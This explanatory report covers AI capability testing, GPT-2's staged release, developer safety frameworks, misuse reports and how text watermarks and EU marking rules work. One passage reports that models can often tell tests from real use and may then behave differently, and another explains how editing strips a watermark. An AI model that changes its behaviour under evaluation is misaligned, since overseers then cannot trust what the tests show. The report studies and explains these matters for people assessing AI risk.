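A test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability. When Ahmed and colleagues started afresh at each chapter and repeated requests that GPT-4.1 had refused, they recovered more text from it than in their main experiment. Similarly, better prompts or tools might produce a more dangerous answer from a model that had seemed harmless.

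High marks for a written plan can overstate its practical value. In a 2025 trial by the research group Active Site, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks over several weeks, some with AI and the internet and others with the internet alone. The whole series was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group. These were about four and five people, too few to detect a modest benefit, and the AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks.

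Graders can also disagree about the same answer. One expert may think a missing detail is trivial while another thinks it would make the plan fail, and few people are qualified to settle the question. A judge model is cheaper, but its verdicts are useful only if they match those of such experts.

Models can also often recognise a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given a random pair with one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings would correctly identify the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the researchers. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but if it does, the test could overstate refusal rates or understate dangerous abilities. Measuring exposure is less vulnerable to this problem, because researchers read the probabilities the model assigns to fixed strings instead of grading an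 answer.

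## Release decisions, misuse reports and labelling rules

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published only the smallest of four versions because it feared misuse of the others. Developers now publish rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. These rules deal mostly with weapons and hacking. Since 2025, OpenAI's rules have not covered propaganda, which was one of its main fears in 2019.

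### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four feared misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing. GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water, and even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half of its samples were reasonable. But someone could run it several times and keep the best result, so OpenAI expected the cost of fake text to fall.

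The larger versions followed over nine months. The scores in the table come from a Cornell University survey, in which people rated how credible GPT-2's news stories were.

| Release (2019) | Weights | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the gaps between stages gave OpenAI time to study each model before releasing a larger one. OpenAI also shared the unreleased versions with partners. Besides Cornell, these included the Middlebury Institute, which studied use by extremists; the University of Texas, which studied detection; and the University of Oregon, which studied bias.

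In Cornell's first experiment, GPT-2 continued a real *New York Times* story 20 times, and the researchers kept the three or four most readable versions. Readers found the 355-million-weight model's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two larger models reached about 75%, similar to the genuine articles. The scores in the table come from a second experiment, which skipped this selection because a spammer producing thousands of texts wouldn't check each one. Many readers noticed mistakes in the stories but explained them away.

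The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and it produced consistent propaganda for each. An existing detector caught only a small share of these texts but almost never flagged human ones. Such a detector can still be enough to expose a large campaign. If it catches 1% of machine-written posts and never flags human ones, the chance of at least one flag among 300 machine-written posts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

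OpenAI's staff also watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no working code, and the discussion had declined by May.

### The November decision and its critics

In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* had warned that a partner's findings or misuse of the third model could still change the plan, but neither did. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also described a new detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's texts, though the company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. Credibility rose only slightly, from 6.72 to 6.91, which made OpenAI more willing to publish.

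That comparison is only with the previous stage. A series of small steps can add up to a large change that no one has to justify in any single decision, and the rise from the May model was more than four times as large. The lack of observed misuse was also weak evidence about governments and other well-resourced groups, which Solaiman and colleagues considered the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2 and the hardest to monitor.

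Withholding GPT-2 was becoming less useful. Students at two universities had replicated the model, and one group had published its version. Other organisations had released larger models since August.

Critics had objected from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reports that academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively. Some said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking publicity. EFF, the digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had given journalists access before researchers and had published a list of dangers instead of a rigorous assessment. In computer security, "responsible disclosure" means keeping a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. EFF rejected OpenAI's comparison with this practice because nobody could issue a fix for fake news and OpenAI had set no date for publication. VentureBeat's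 *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* pointed out that outsiders could not properly check either the results or the danger without the full model.

Hugh Zhang argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that secrecy suits weapons but not tools of deception such as Photoshop, which lose most of their power once the public knows about them. Zhang also found GPT-2's samples too incoherent to misuse directly. For example, the unicorns in the best-known sample are named after their single horn but have four horns. A reply, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, countered that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

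Zhang was right about GPT-2 itself, as far as the public record shows. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) summarises an essay in which Jack Clark, one of the researchers behind the decision, looks back on it. By then, anyone could train a similar model for about $20. Clark compares the decision to a bet on financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

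### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as a paid online service, at first only to people it had approved. According to Tech Policy Press' *In the Name of Openness*, about a thousand words cost between 0.1 and 7 cents, and users could not access the model's weights.

Publishing weights can't be undone, but a company that hosts its own model can read requests, block users or change the model. That control lasts only as long as the weights stay private. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked 12 days after its developer opened a hosted version.

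OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, free and without a waiting list. ChatGPT could write far better than GPT-2, but OpenAI no longer tried to limit how many people could generate fluent text. It focused instead on which requests the model should refuse, and relied on fine-tuning and filters to stop harmful ones.

### How safety frameworks work

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The frameworks differ in detail but share a basic procedure:

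1. The developer names the risks it will track, such as help with biological weapons.
2. For each risk it sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said it will require stronger safeguards.
3. It tests new models to see whether they have reached a threshold or might be close.
4. If one has, or if the developer can't rule it out, the developer adds safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights.
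5. Senior staff decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

Claude Opus 4 went through this procedure in May 2025. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The planning trial described in the previous section was part of the evidence. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed this threshold, and released it with stronger filters and security.

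None of the three companies has a threshold for the length or fluency of text. Under their frameworks, long-form ability matters when it makes another danger worse, for example when a model can write a complete and correct plan instead of scattered facts.

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2. The concerns had shifted since 2019, when the corresponding experiment was about propaganda. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and judged that it still fell short of the company's "High" threshold.

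The frameworks are mostly promises that a company can rewrite. OpenAI's April 2025 version lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, arguing that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful developers. It also added regular public reports on risk. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them choose the thresholds.

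### Persuasion enters OpenAI's framework and leaves it

Under its first framework, OpenAI tracked four risks, including persuasion. A model would be rated "High" if its content was about as persuasive as a winning political candidate or one of the world's most influential people. OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated "Medium" or lower with safeguards in place.

GPT-4o narrowly reached "Medium" for persuasion in 2024, its highest rating in any of the four categories. OpenAI had compared the model's articles and conversations on political topics with articles by professional writers. The AI versions weren't more persuasive overall, but they did better in three of 12 comparisons.

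In February 2025, OpenAI added Deep Research, a tool for writing long reports, to ChatGPT but withheld its model from outside developers while it reconsidered how to test for persuasion. It was worried about what people might build with such a model at scale. Developers got access that June.

In April, OpenAI adopted a new framework that removed persuasion from the tracked risks. The framework covered biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI defined severe as causing thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

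*Fortune* reported objections to the change that month. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology and media, said manipulation could be especially dangerous for children and people under authoritarian governments.

OpenAI's criteria fit weapons better than propaganda, which usually works slowly and through many channels. The persuasion experiments described earlier show that researchers can measure changes in opinion, but it is much harder to link a shift of a few points to damage on the scale OpenAI requires. A framework built on that scale will leave out harms that are widespread but individually small.

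In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Within five months, two leading developers had reached opposite conclusions about whether a safety framework should cover this risk.

### What the misuse reports record

Because the companies host their models, they can look for misuse in their own records. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including influence operations, scams and hacking groups. Its June 2025 report describes ten cases.

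All the misuses that OpenAI listed in 2019 have since occurred, some of them with long texts. In February 2025 OpenAI described a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write Spanish-language articles critical of the United States and placed them on mainstream Latin American news sites, sometimes as paid content. In a case from the June report, the operators generated dozens of short comments attacking a Taiwanese video game and then a long article saying that the game had provoked a backlash.

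Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a company selling political influence had used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts. Claude wrote comments and decided when an account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but no post went viral. In August 2025 Anthropic described a Telegram bot for romance scams that had more than 10,000 monthly users and used Claude to write emotionally convincing messages.

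The measured reach of misuse has mostly been small. In its first detailed report on influence operations, published in May 2024, OpenAI rated five operations on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts, and none scored above 2. But likes, views and followers don't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and a scam can do serious damage with only a few victims.

These reports can't show how common misuse is, because a company sees only what passes through its own products and has no records from models that people download and run themselves. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, which it refused to do. OpenAI learned of the wider operation only because the user later returned for help editing status reports, which described hundreds of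 staff and thousands of fake accounts. The status reports also suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools.

The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have more reason to describe cases they stopped than ones they missed. They don't say how many investigations they left out or what share of misuse their methods catch, so a rise in published cases could come from more misuse or from more investigators. Some of the largest effects of AI-generated text don't count as misuse. For example, a person who sells hundreds of AI-drafted novels may break no rule, even if this greatly changes the book market.

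### How a text watermark works

Once a text has left the company's service, readers need another way to find out where it came from. Detectors look for typical AI phrasing and make the errors described earlier. A watermark is a pattern that the provider deliberately puts into the text.

Claude's watermark, which Anthropic announced in August 2026, is a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model's program normally uses an ordinary random number to draw each token. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and the few preceding words determine the draw instead.

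A simplified version of Google DeepMind's method shows how this leaves a trace. Suppose the next word after "The weather today was cold and" is "overcast" with probability 0.6 or "grey" with probability 0.4.

1. The program uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate word a value of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin.
2. It draws two words according to the model's probabilities. Both draws may give the same word.
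3. If the two words differ and only one has the value 1, that word wins. Otherwise the program picks one of the two at random.

The draws differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). When they differ, the chance that at least one word has the value 1 is 75%, and when they are the same it is 50%. The chosen word therefore has the value 1 with probability

0.48 × 0.75 + 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.62

In text written without the key, that probability would be 0.5. The key makes particular words more likely in any one sentence, but these effects cancel out over many contexts, so "overcast" still appears 60% of the time and readers don't notice the watermark. When Google DeepMind used its watermark on part of Gemini's traffic, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between watermarked and unwatermarked responses.

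To check a text, a program with the key recalculates the values and counts the 1s. If every word involved a choice like this one, n words would contain 0.62n of them on average instead of 0.5n. The standard deviation of the count in unmarked text is √n / 2, so the typical score is

z = 0.12n / (√n / 2) = 0.24√n

| Words with a choice | Typical number of 1s | Standard deviations above chance | Chance of such a count without a watermark |
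|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15.5 | 1.2 | about 12% |
| 100 | 62 | 2.4 | about 0.8% |
| 400 | 248 | 4.8 | less than 1 in a million |

One paragraph is weak evidence, but a report of several pages can be nearly conclusive. Real systems run many rounds of this contest for each word, with separate values for each round, so they need less text than the table suggests.

The watermark can barely influence the choice of word when only one fits. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica". If the model gives one word a probability of 0.99, the watermark raises the chance of a 1 only from 50% to 50.5%. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry weaker watermarks than stories or essays of the same length.

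Editing a text weakens its watermark disproportionately, because each word's value also depends on the words before it. If it depends on the previous four and an editor replaces one word in ten at random, a value stays intact only when all five words are unchanged, which happens 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The score for 400 words then falls from 4.8 to 2.8. Replacing half the words leaves only 3% of the values intact and practically removes the watermark.

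### What Claude's mark can and can't show

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists nearly every Claude model still in use as watermarked worldwide. Six older models may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the sampling settings, probably in part because a temperature near zero leaves almost no random choices to steer. In November 2026, Anthropic extended the mark to three models launched before the legal deadline, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

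A detected mark means that Claude probably processed the text. It doesn't show who had the ideas or wrote the first draft. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a person's own writing may carry the mark even if Claude only proofread it. Anthropic considers this unlikely for light corrections, where Claude chooses few of the words. A translation is more likely to carry the mark because Claude chooses every word.

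A missing watermark is even weaker evidence of a text's origin than a detected one. AI-generated text may have no detectable watermark because it is short, heavily edited or written by another company's model. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports that a developer has already released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark.

Most readers can't check for the mark themselves, because Anthropic has so far limited its text detector to organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to some businesses with their own legal duties.

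### The European Union's marking rules

Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies whose AI systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the deadlines as 2 August 2026 for systems placed on the market from that day and 2 December 2026 for older ones. Both dates have passed. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the rules also apply to American companies whose output reaches users in the EU.

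The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, roughly 130 to 150 English words.

The labelling rules largely exempt short suggestions but cover whole documents. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published on 20 July, single words, image captions, grammar corrections and translations need no mark. Summaries need one, as does rewriting that changes the style, structure and meaning of a text. Anthropic watermarks translations, which goes further than the guidelines require. The guidelines also exempt text autocompletion from a separate duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI.

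A cut-off based on the length of each output misses text that builds up gradually. Someone who writes an essay by accepting one short suggestion after another may never receive an output long enough to need a watermark under the code.

The duty to show readers a visible label is narrower. It applies only to publishers of text meant to inform the public about matters of public interest, so a romance novel wouldn't normally need a label. Publishers can also leave out the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Freshfields adds that publishers must document how they organise these reviews but needn't record each one. An outsider may find it hard to tell how carefully a text was reviewed.

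According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed the code by 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among them, nor was xAI, which makes Grok. The law applies to these companies in the EU whether or not they sign, but watermarking is hard to enforce for models with downloadable weights because users can run them with their own token-sampling code.

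Each provider still has its own key, so anyone checking where a text came from has to try one detector after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. The law requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, says that no existing method meets all four requirements. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code treats watermark detection in free-form text as one of the less reliable methods.
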